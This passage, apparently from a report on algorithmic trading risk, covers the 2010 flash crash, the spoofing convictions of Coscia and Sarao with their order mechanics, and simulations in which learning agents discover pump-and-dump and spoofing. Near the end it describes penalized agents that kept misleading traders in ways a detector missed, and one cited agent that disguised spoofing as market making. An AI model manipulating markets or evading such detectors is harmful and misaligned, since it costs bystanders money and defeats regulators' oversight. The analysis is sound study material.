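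They describe their evidence as "suggestive", and it doesn't explain why the arbitrageurs stopped. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) offer one possible reason in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, which examines the order book millisecond by millisecond. At about the moment the crash began, reports of SPY trades started to reach the market late, and the delay grew. When it reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders who couldn't trust the prices on their screens would have had good reason to stay out of the market. But heavy trading could equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call the idea "preliminary and tenuous". If it's right, the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery than is usually thought.

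Their main finding supports the joint report. A nervous market and a large, badly executed sale are enough to explain the order-book data. They think it highly unlikely that the London trader Navinder Sarao, whom American authorities later accused of placing deceptive orders that day, caused the crash. The fund's order was probably necessary for a crash of this size, but not sufficient on its own. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) likewise said in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

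### The argument over a warning signal

If the market was already fragile, someone might have seen the crash coming. In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argued that this was possible. Market makers leave when they lose too much to better-informed traders. Easley and colleagues call order flow "toxic" when the risk of such losses is high, and they proposed a measure of this toxicity, known as VPIN.

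To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and averages the imbalance across blocks. If 300 contracts in a block of 1,000 came from eager buyers and 700 from eager sellers, the imbalance is 400 contracts, or 0.4 of the block's volume. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash.

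Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, checked this and found that VPIN reached its record after the crash, not before it. They also found it a poor predictor of short-term volatility. In a 2014 rejoinder, Easley and colleagues accused them of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate". Andersen and Bondarenko called this "absurd and ironic".

The dispute was bad-tempered, but it concerns a real measurement problem. Trade records often don't show whether the buyer or the seller initiated a trade, so for VPIN this must be inferred. Easley and colleagues' preferred method infers it from price changes over a whole block or interval of trading. If the price falls a lot, the method treats nearly all of the volume as selling, and VPIN rises. A volatile market therefore produces a high reading almost automatically. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko controlled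 for current volume and volatility and found that VPIN added nothing to a forecast of future volatility. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* checked the method against more accurate records of who initiated each trade and found that it did worse than a simpler rule that classifies trades one at a time.

The critics have the better of this. An alarm that mostly reports that prices are already moving is not much of a warning.

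### Treasuries in 2014 and cryptocurrencies in 2025

Later episodes show that prices can swing this suddenly without a huge order or a secret one. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a flash rally. Five official bodies, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, investigated and found no single cause. As in 2010, the quantity of waiting orders had shrunk before the sharpest move, but the investigators found no equivalent of the 75,000-contract order. Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events might be part of a "new normal".

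On 10 October 2025, by contrast, the source of the selling was obvious. President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff, and cryptocurrency prices dropped. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions, as counted by the data firm CoinGlass, in the largest such wave on record.

The exchanges were following rules they had published in advance. Suppose a customer puts up $1,000 and borrows enough to hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. If bitcoin falls by 9%, the customer has lost $900, and the exchange's software sells the position before the remaining $100 disappears. The sale pushes the price down, which can force the software to close the next customer's position too. If the exchange can't find buyers at a good enough price and its reserve fund runs short, it may also close the positions of customers who had correctly bet on a fall.

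Something similar to the broken links of 2010 happened as well. A digital token called USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so people who had borrowed against USDe lost their positions because of a price found only on that exchange.

Traders have anticipated this kind of loop before. Kyle and Obizhaeva point out that before the crash of October 1987, people openly discussed the danger of "portfolio insurance", a strategy that sells more as prices fall. Most experts dismissed the worry because the amounts looked too small. They also describe an estimate that in 2008 and 2009, a 1% fall in prices would have forced certain funds to sell about $1 billion, enough to cause another 1% fall. Beyond that point, a small drop could keep itself going.

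The mutual fund's rule in 2010 was private, and other traders didn't know how much the fund had left to sell. Published liquidation rules are fairer to customers, but they let everyone estimate the price at which forced selling will start. A trader who would gain from a crash, or a program that had learned to look for one, could try to push the price to that level.

### Many programs, each following its own rule

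The five questions are harder to answer for 2010 than for Knight, because they have to be put to several programs at once.

| Program | Its rule | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's sell program | Sell 9% of recent volume | Sold faster as trading became more frantic |
| High-frequency traders' programs | Hold little and sell before prices drop | Passed contracts on instead of absorbing them |
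| Arbitrage programs | Buy where it's cheap, sell where it's dear | Carried the selling into shares, then apparently stopped |
| Stop orders | Sell if the price reaches a set level | Sold into an almost empty order book |

The sell program and the stop orders were not optimizing anything. Some of the high-frequency programs may have been, but Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers can't see how those algorithms worked. The crash does not seem to have been the goal of any person or program. People chose the individual rules, most of which worked well enough on other days, and the harm came from how the rules interacted.

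The fund received terrible prices in the crash, which didn't serve its objective. The high-frequency traders benefited from their rule because it kept their holdings small in a falling market. A trader with almost any goal would want to avoid a large holding while prices collapse, so limiting risk is the nearest thing here to one of Bostrom's convergent means. But trading firms normally set such limits themselves, and nothing suggests that the programs came up with them.

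Brittleness best describes the failure, and it applies to the market more than to any one program. The fund's program was arguably also misspecified, since its instructions left out the price. None of the programs resisted correction. The exchange's pause stopped all E-mini trading at once, and the sell program then carried on until 2:51, when it had sold all 75,000 contracts.

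## Spoofing programs written by human traders

Nobody seems to have planned the flash crash, but at least one trader was spoofing the E-mini market that day. Navinder Sarao, who worked from his home in west London, was placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The US Congress made spoofing a crime later that year.

### Why a false order moves the price

When many people are waiting to buy something and few are waiting to sell it, the price is likely to rise. Trading programs put this idea into a formula. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give the classic version, known as the imbalance:

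imbalance = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

Here *B* is the quantity waiting at the best bid and *A* is the quantity waiting at the best offer. The imbalance is near 1 when almost all the waiting orders come from buyers and near −1 when almost all come from sellers. It helps forecast the next move in the mid price. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gould and Bonart found a statistically significant link between the two for ten actively traded Nasdaq stocks.

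A program can also turn the balance of orders into an estimate of the price:

size-weighted price = (bid × *A* + offer × *B*) / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose buyers want 10 units at 100 and sellers offer 10 units at 101. The size-weighted price is 100.5, the same as the mid price. If a trader then adds 90 false units to the bid, the size-weighted price rises to (100 × 10 + 101 × 100) / 110, or about 100.9.

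Nobody has traded and the mid price is still 100.5, but any program that relies on the size-weighted price now values the asset 0.4 higher than before. If the program is set to buy, this higher value favors paying 101 now, before the price goes up. The trader who added the 90 units is selling at 101 and cancels the false bid as soon as the sale goes through.

Cancelling the false bid costs nothing, but if someone sells to it first, the trader is left with 90 unwanted units. Fabre and Challet say spoofers therefore rarely put false orders at the best price. They place them further down the book, where orders are less likely to trade but still affect programs that read several price levels.

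Tao and colleagues work through a small example of this trade-off. A trader needs two units, and sellers offer one at 10 and one at 11, so buying now costs 21. If the trader waits, all prices will move up by one with probability *r* and otherwise down by one. A false sell order reduces the probability of a rise to *s*. But with probability *q*, someone buys from the false order, and the trader must then replace that unit at a loss of one.

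| Choice | Average cost | If *r* = 50%, *s* = 40%, *q* = 10% | If *q* = 50% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Wait | 19 + 4*r* | 21 | 21 |
| Wait and spoof | 19 + 4*s* + *q* | 20.7 | 21.1 |

With these numbers, spoofing saves money if the false order has a 10% chance of trading and loses money if the chance is 50%. Spoofing saves money when other traders react strongly to orders that rarely trade.

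Spoofing works on people too. The Korean stock exchange published the total volume of buy and sell orders for each stock until the end of 2001. According to Tao and colleagues, it stopped in 2002 to discourage spoofing, though it also began to show the volumes at the ten best prices on each side instead of five.

Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders at the exchange Coinbase, and used it to calculate whether a spoofer could have profited from each order. They found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. This doesn't show that the traders meant to mislead anyone, because an honest large order moves the price just as a false one does, and honest traders often cancel orders. American law therefore defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, which prosecutors have to prove.

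### Michael Coscia's decoy

Much of the proof against Michael Coscia, the founder of Panther Energy Trading, came from his software. Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. The appeal judgment, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes how they worked.

The programs placed a small order that Coscia wanted to trade and much larger orders on the other side of the book. The table shows one round in copper futures. Prices are in the exchange's units, and the smallest possible move is five units.

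| Step | Small order | Large orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | Coscia sells 5 at 32755 |
| 2 | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765 | Coscia buys 5 at 32750 |

The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned the smallest possible price move on five contracts. The programs repeated this tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders. Coscia made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each large order.

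The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the software to act "like a decoy". Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or if one of them began to trade, or once the small order had traded in full.

The trading records matched Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the order book for more than a second, whereas 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. A compliance director at a second exchange said that, of the traders they had looked at in that period, only Coscia cancelled large and small orders at completely different rates.

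The people who lost money were professionals with algorithms of their own. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said the firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Another firm lost $10,000 in an hour, and the founder of a third estimated its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them while they were in the book, and some people did. His lawyers added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. Their point about cancellation rates is fair, but it doesn't explain why his programs protected only the large orders from trading. When regulators asked Coscia about that, he said it was "just how it was programmed".

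In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. It was the first conviction for spoofing under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in August 2017. Judge Ripple wrote that the program's three rules for canceling orders, read together, clearly indicated an intent to cancel.

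### Navinder Sarao's layers

Sarao began with ordinary trading software. In June 2009 he emailed the company that supplied it to ask for "a cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order when the market approached its price. He also wanted to enter many orders at different prices with one click. The criminal complaint by FBI agent Gregory LaBerta, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), quotes these emails at length. By November Sarao was asking for the code so that he could make new versions himself.

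The program placed several sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them with the market, so that they stayed visible but almost never traded. Each order was for 200 to 900 contracts, in a market where the average order was for seven. According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), Sarao eventually cancelled over 99% of these orders.

The orders pushed prices down, and Sarao profited by repeatedly selling contracts and buying them back slightly cheaper. According to broker records from 2012 onwards, he almost always used a different program for these genuine trades, so the layering program only had to create a false impression.

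Sarao also used simpler methods. One morning in March 2014 he placed an order to buy 2,000 E-minis at $1,839.25, worth about $184 million. A fraction of a second later he offered 169 for sale at $1,839.50, one price step higher. He sold 20 and cancelled the large order. About four seconds after the first attempt he placed the large order again, and the remaining 149 sold within a millisecond. No person could have reacted that quickly, so the buyers were almost certainly programs. A step of 25 cents is worth $12.50 per contract, or about $2,100 for all 169.

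Exchanges noticed Sarao's cancellations as early as 2009. He told them, falsely, that he cancelled his orders by hand. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, CME Group wrote to him about a related practice, entering and cancelling orders before the market opened. It told him that such orders had to be in good faith. Sarao told his broker that he had called CME and "told em to kiss my ass". He kept spoofing until at least April 2014.

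British police arrested Sarao in April 2015. A whistleblower had helped American authorities build the case, according to the whistleblower's law firm, Hagens Berman. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted illicit gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served (four months in a British jail) and a year of home confinement.

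### How much Sarao contributed to the crash

On the day of the crash, Sarao's layered orders totaled between $170 million and just over $200 million. They made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders in the book over about two hours, according to the CFTC complaint that Hagens Berman quotes. By early afternoon the book held more than twice as many sell orders as buy orders, as Fortune (2015) reported from the criminal complaint. Sarao made almost $900,000 that day, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

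Prosecutors and the CFTC said Sarao's orders contributed to the extreme imbalance before the crash. This doesn't contradict the earlier official account, in which the mutual fund's sale set off the fall. According to City AM's *Three surprising takes from the "flash crash" trader Navinder Singh Sarao*, the authorities' view is that his activity helps explain why that sale did so much damage. If false orders had already made buyers nervous, fewer would have been there to absorb the sale.

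Sarao's part in the crash was probably small. At that day's prices, his layered orders amounted to roughly 3,100 to 3,700 contracts, whereas the fund's program had actually sold about 35,000 by the time trading paused. Each of those sales used up a waiting bid, while Sarao's false orders could affect the price only if other traders reacted to them. According to LaBerta's affidavit, analysts found layering on about 63% of the almost 400 days of Sarao's trading they examined, but the market crashed on only one of them. His program therefore wasn't enough to cause a crash by itself, though it might have mattered more on a day when the market was already fragile.

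Aldrich and colleagues likewise doubted that Sarao caused the crash. His guilty plea doesn't settle whether he did, because he admitted to moving prices and profiting from it, not to causing the crash. He plausibly contributed, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much.

### A bank's settlement and a disputed case in India

Sarao and Coscia ran small operations, but larger firms have also been accused of spoofing. In 2020 the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to settle spoofing allegations, according to Tao and colleagues. That is more than 600 times what Coscia made, though a settlement includes penalties and so isn't comparable to a trader's profit. In 2019 the high-frequency firm Tower Research Capital agreed to pay about $60 million to settle similar allegations.

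On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order accusing Jane Street, a larger trading firm, of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. An option on an index pays out according to the index's level, so someone with a large options position can gain by moving the underlying shares. Jane Street is fighting the accusation, which concerns real trades rather than spoofing.

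In its order, SEBI alleged that Jane Street first bought bank shares and futures heavily, which raised the index, while building a much larger options position that would gain from a fall. Jane Street then allegedly sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index back down. SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore (about 48 billion rupees). It barred the firm from trading in India, and lifted the ban on 18 July after Jane Street placed that sum in escrow.

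Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were ordinary index arbitrage. In October 2026, its lawyers told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had sometimes moved against its positions (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). The firm also says that investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

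SEBI replies that Jane Street has received more than 10 gigabytes of data and still hasn't clearly explained its trades. SEBI's lawyer said the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could satisfy SEBI that it hadn't manipulated the market. Jane Street now wants further records, including detailed order logs, but SEBI says it has already provided everything it relied on. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on that request. SEBI says it is still investigating, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether any manipulation took place.

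Arbitrage and manipulation can involve the same trades. An arbitrageur who buys shares and bets against the index through options may push the index up by accident. So SEBI has to show that Jane Street moved the price on purpose, and the direction of the trades and their profits can't prove that on their own.

### People chose the deception

The five questions are easier to answer for Coscia and Sarao, because Coscia was convicted by a jury and Sarao pleaded guilty. Their programs followed fixed rules and didn't search for better tactics. Coscia found his tactic himself. He told regulators that he had watched the screen and noticed that more trades took place when one side of the order book was larger than the other. He then hired someone to write software that created this imbalance.

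Spoofing served both men's objective of making money until the authorities caught them. It is less clear whether it would serve very different objectives. A false bid helps a seller and hurts a buyer, while a false offer does the reverse, and Coscia's programs used both within a second. Almost anyone with a large order to fill could therefore benefit from misleading other traders, which makes spoofing a more general tactic than pushing the price in one direction, although it is still a way of trading at a better price. Because people chose to spoof, these cases provide little evidence about what a machine would choose.

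Neither program resisted correction. The cancellation rules kept other traders from filling the false orders, but did not stop anyone from switching either program off. Sarao himself resisted correction by giving the exchanges false answers about how he cancelled his orders.

Spoofing also exposed a weakness in the programs it targeted. They used the balance of buy and sell orders to forecast prices, which was reasonable as long as most orders came from people willing to trade. Someone who knew this could change the forecast by placing orders and then canceling them, at almost no cost. Researchers fooled an image classifier in much the same way by altering a photograph of a panda, though spoofers had money to gain. A learning program that could place and cancel orders as freely would have the same incentive, and in simulations some have learned to manipulate markets without being told to.

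## Learning agents that discover market manipulation in simulation

Coscia and Sarao devised their tactics themselves and then obtained software to carry them out. Researchers have since built simulated markets to test whether a program can arrive at similar tactics on its own, just by looking for profitable trades, and several programs have done so. These results are weaker evidence the more of the manipulation the designers had already built into the actions, the reward or the simulated market.

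### Ready-made manipulation

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader moving around a small grid. Each square represents a different combination of two contracts, and one square is the target. An obstacle, representing a contract that is hard to buy, blocks the direct route. The trader can buy and sell honestly or use manipulative versions of the same actions, which push the obstacle aside. From one square, spoofing reaches the target in two moves, while the honest route takes four.

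Spoofing was therefore bound to look attractive. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues explain that they chose their grids partly because manipulation might not be profitable on others. They also used value iteration, which works out the best action in each square from full knowledge of the rules, so their trader didn't learn by trial and error.

Their work is more useful as a study of deterrence. An ordinary manipulative action lost the agent one point. Raising that loss to 4.53 points, as a fine would, made honest trading the best choice in every square. When manipulation instead worked only one time in ten, spoofing was still among the best actions in several squares.

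A designer can also build the behaviour into the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, gave one of their programs extra reward for trading a lot and labelled it the manipulator. The program traded on recorded cryptocurrency prices that its orders couldn't affect, so it couldn't manipulate the market.

### A search that found pump-and-dump

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys an asset to push up its price and then sells to people attracted by the rise. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) showed that a search for profit can find this tactic even when none of the available actions is manipulative on its own.

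Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 10,000 random scripts, each a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm ran every script in a simulated market and kept the 400 that made the most money. It replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400 and altered some instructions at random. Over 1,500 rounds, it simulated the market 15 million times.

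The winning script bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. The other 900 simulated traders, who partly followed trends, then kept the price rising after the script had almost stopped buying. The script sold its shares to them at the higher price.

Mizuta also ran the search on prices that the script's trades couldn't change. Developers usually test trading programs this way, checking what they would have earned on historical data. The script didn't learn to manipulate the market in this test, because a program can't learn to exploit its effect on prices if it has none. It mostly bought shares priced below the value Mizuta assigned to any left over at the end.

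The simulated market made the discovery fairly easy, though. Each trader gave the asset's underlying value a random weight of up to 1 and the recent price trend a random weight of up to 100, so a price rise tended to cause further rises. Every script also faced the same traders making the same random choices. The search therefore produced a list of good trades for one day, which would be no use on another.

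Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and argues that one success is enough to show that a program can discover manipulation. That's right, but a single run can't show how often this would happen.

### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when a market maker's program would learn to spoof. At each step the program can post an order for one unit, post a large order that it cancels before the next step, trade immediately, or do nothing. It knows how many units it holds and whether the order book contains mostly buyers, mostly sellers or a balance of the two. Its reward is

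reward = change in wealth − *α* × (units held)²

where *α* measures how much the market maker dislikes the risk of holding a large position, whether it has bought too much or sold too much.

None of these actions is spoofing by itself. Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the program posts a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other. Suppose the program wants to sell Apple shares while sellers dominate the book. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a sell order at the best price had a 44% chance of trading within five seconds when sellers dominated and a 58% chance when buyers did. For Cisco, the chances were 7% and 18%. The program can post a large buy order to tilt the book towards buyers, then post its sell order when it is more likely to trade.

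Cartea and colleagues calculated the best strategy and assumed that a good learner would find it, so their main result doesn't depend on any particular learning method. They proved that, for some values of *α*, this strategy includes spoofing if sell orders are more likely to trade than buy orders in a book full of buyers, and buy orders are more likely to trade than sell orders in a book full of sellers. All six stocks they examined met this condition. A market maker with a low *α* spoofs more often because it is less averse to someone trading against the large order.

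The designers still influence the result here, though more subtly than in a grid with an action labelled "manipulative". In the model, a large order is as likely to trade as a small one, and at most one unit of it can trade, whereas a real spoofer risks far more. The large order's only advantage over a small one is that it shifts the balance of the order book, so an honest market maker would have little reason to use it.

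In the model, the program also sometimes does better if the large order trades, because it can quickly resell what it has bought. The usual description of spoofing leaves this case out. In later slides, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) reserve the word "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would rather the large order didn't trade. They point out that American law misses the other cases because it depends on the intent to cancel. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, extended the model to several price levels, price trends and large orders that trade more than one unit, and manipulation remained possible in every version.

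### Profit from a round trip

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market with no order book or other traders. Their program chooses how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps, and a formula moves the price. The program must start and end with no holdings, so any profit it can expect has to come from its own effect on the price.

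That effect has two parts. Buying a quantity *v* raises the market price for all later trades by *θv*^*δ*, and selling lowers it by the same amount. The trader also pays *κv* per unit above the current market price when buying, or receives that much less when selling, but this second effect disappears before the next step. Random noise moves the price as well, though it averages out to zero. Over a whole round trip,

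expected profit = −Σ (lasting price change from each trade × sum of all later trades) − *κ* Σ *v*²

where sales count as negative trades. Suppose the program buys *a* three times and then sells 3*a*. The first purchase raises the price for later trades that add up to −*a*, the second for trades that add up to −2*a*, and the third for the final sale of 3*a*. This gives

expected profit = 6*θa*^(1+*δ*) − 12*κa*²

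Tsaknaki and colleagues set *θ* = 0.0001, *κ* = 0.0003 and *δ* = 0.1. The table shows the round trip for two purchase sizes. Prices are relative to the starting price, and the numbers are in hundred-thousandths.

| Trade | Average price if *a* = 0.05 | Average price if *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy *a* | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| Buy *a* | +8.9 | +14.5 |
| Buy *a* | +16.3 | +23.0 |
| Sell 3*a* | +17.7 | +7.5 |
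| **Expected profit** | **+1.3** | **−4.2** |

The round trip makes money with the small purchases but loses money with the large ones. Because *δ* is low, buying four times as much at each step raises the lasting effect on the price by only about 15%, but it quadruples the temporary cost per unit. The round trip breaks even when *a* is about 0.14. If the lasting effect grew in proportion to the size of the trade (*δ* = 1) and the other numbers stayed the same, every round trip would lose money on average.

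### When learning beat calculation

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their program with deep deterministic policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. One neural network, the actor, takes the program's holdings, the time and the price as input and outputs a quantity to trade. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward that trade will eventually bring. Training adjusts the critic to match the rewards the program receives, and adjusts the actor towards trades with high estimated rewards. It also adds random changes to the actor's output so that the program tries different trades, and these changes shrink over time.

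After 500 practice runs, the program bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. It had less to discover than this suggests, because the reward set the direction of the early trades and the round-trip rule required the final one. The reward at each step was the price times the quantity bought, minus a cost, which favours buying at any positive price. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the program sold first and bought back at the end. Training did make the program's trades smaller, and in the four-step example the size of the trades determines whether the round trip is profitable.

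The researchers compared the program with a more traditional method that had a large advantage, because it used the correct formula for price impact. It only had to estimate *θ*, *κ* and *δ* from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders and then calculate the best round trip. The table gives the average profit, in ten-thousandths, over 1,000 new simulations for each method and for a strategy calculated from the true parameter values.

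| Volatility | Learning program | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| Intermediate (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At intermediate volatility, the learning program outperformed the traditional method, even when the latter had ten times as much data. Noise distorted the traditional method's estimates of *δ*, which were 0.79 from 500 orders and 0.48 from 5,000, when the true value was 0.1. At low volatility, the traditional method estimated *δ* at 0.15 from 5,000 orders and earned more than twice as much as the program. With only 500 orders, the traditional method still lost money.

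At high volatility, the program's average profit of 11 was too small to distinguish from luck, and the traditional method lost heavily on average.

High volatility is the realistic case, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The value of *δ* also strongly favours manipulation. Sato and Kanazawa measured an exponent of about 0.5 in Tokyo, although for whole runs of trades, which isn't quite the same quantity. Using 0.5 in the four-step example cuts the highest possible expected profit by 98%.

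Still, noise makes the opportunity harder to detect without removing it. At high volatility, the strategy based on the true values still has a positive expected profit. Someone who could repeat it tens of thousands of times, about as often as Coscia's programs repeated a tiny trade, would probably come out ahead.

### Training a program not to spoof

A developer whose trading program might learn to manipulate the market could try to penalize manipulation during training. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested this in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders, including ten high-frequency traders that predict prices from the order book.

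Byrd used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that continually updates an estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. The program could buy immediately, place bids just below the market price, cancel or refresh them, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It learned to buy shares, place large bids that made demand look strong, and sell once the order-book traders had pushed up the price.

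To recognize spoofing and discourage it, Byrd ran a hand-written spoofing program in the same market and trained a neural network to distinguish that program's orders from other traders' orders. The network scores a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations from 0 to 1, with higher scores for activity that looks more like spoofing. One version of the penalty multiplies the profit from a successful trade by one minus this score, so a score of 0.9 leaves the learning agent with credit for a tenth of the profit. The other version doesn't change the reward but makes the agent less likely to take actions that would raise the score.

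| Program | Spoofing score | Its daily profit | Typical order-book trader's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, no penalty | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Penalty on profit | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Penalty on choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both penalties cut the score by at least 90% and the program's profit by about two-thirds. They also eliminated the unpenalized program's rare, enormous losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accidentally accepted its false bids.

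Byrd concludes that the penalized programs made good profits without learning to spoof. The last column of the table makes this doubtful. With a penalty in place, a typical order-book trader still lost about 47 times as much as in a market where the program couldn't spoof. The program earned about 50 times as much as one that could only buy, sell or wait. Perhaps it found a legitimate use for its extra actions, but it may also have misled the order-book traders in a way that didn't resemble the hand-written example.

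A low score from the detector doesn't show that the agent has stopped spoofing, because the agent was trained to lower that score. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognizes, and suggests using several detectors. Byrd also cites an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a program trained to avoid detection learned to disguise spoofing as market making.

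Removing the ability to place and cancel bids stopped the manipulation completely, but it reduced profit by over 99%. It would also rule out market making, which depends on posting offers and withdrawing them when prices change.

The damage to others was much larger than the program's gain. Without a penalty, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the program kept less than 1% of that. The rest went to bystanders on the other side of the bad trades. A regulator who looked only for unusual profits could easily underestimate the harm.

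### From simulation to real markets

Unlike real traders, the victims in these simulations don't adapt. Byrd's order-book traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and kept using the same rule. A real firm would soon change its program or stop trading, which would make the manipulation less profitable. Mizuta's trend followers likewise never changed how they responded to a sudden rise.

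The designers also largely choose how prices respond. Cartea and colleagues had the best data, but they assumed that a large order always tilts the order book. When they relaxed this assumption, spoofing could still be profitable in some stocks if the large order tilted the book only half the time. For Cisco and Intel, it might have to do so nearly every time.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a learning program discovered manipulation in a live market. In 2023 the Dutch regulator found no reinforcement learning at the four large trading firms it examined, so there may have been few opportunities for this to happen. A case could also be hard to recognize. Byrd notes that, under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing, so a program that learned to spoof without anyone intending it might not break the rule. The jury that convicted Coscia had heard his programmer describe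 what Coscia asked for, but with a learned tactic there may be no such request.

Mizuta's comparison suggests that the risk is greatest when a program trains in a market that reacts to its trades. A program trained only on historical prices cannot learn that its trades move the market, so it will handle large orders poorly. This gives firms a good commercial reason to build a simulator in which prices react, or to let the program learn from live trading, but either change also makes it possible for the program to learn manipulation.

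### The search chose the tactic

These programs were all optimizing, unlike the ones at Knight or those that Coscia and Sarao used. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues wrote the manipulative actions and left the program to choose only when to use them. In Mizuta's and Byrd's experiments, a search or learning process assembled the harmful behaviour from ordinary trades and orders. The same is partly true of Tsaknaki and colleagues' program, although its reward and the round-trip rule also helped produce the behaviour.

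These cases are misspecification because the manipulation generally served the objective as written. The designers rewarded profit without specifying how the program should make it. Byrd's first program made more money than Byrd's honest programs because it was better at its assigned task, and its behavior did not come from a bug or unusual conditions.

The experiments provide much weaker evidence about instrumental convergence, because all the programs that found manipulation had some version of the same goal. Cartea and colleagues' market maker did use manipulation for two purposes within that goal, to get rid of unwanted holdings and to make quick profits. But nobody gave the programs very different goals in the same market to see whether they would all manipulate it. A pump-and-dump would not help a program that had to keep prices steady, for example.

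None of the programs resisted being switched off, and none had the means to. The closest possible case is that Byrd's penalized programs kept misleading other traders in a way the detector missed. They could have done this without any goal of hiding, because training would have favoured any strategy that made money and scored low on the detector, honest or not.

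## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The programs in Mizuta's and Byrd's simulations manipulated their markets alone, but a seller usually can't keep prices high unless its rivals do too, because its customers would go to a cheaper one. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices at cartel-like levels without any agreement or communication. Competition authorities typically pursue only explicit agreements, so they would have little basis for acting if pricing programs learned to collude tacitly by themselves.

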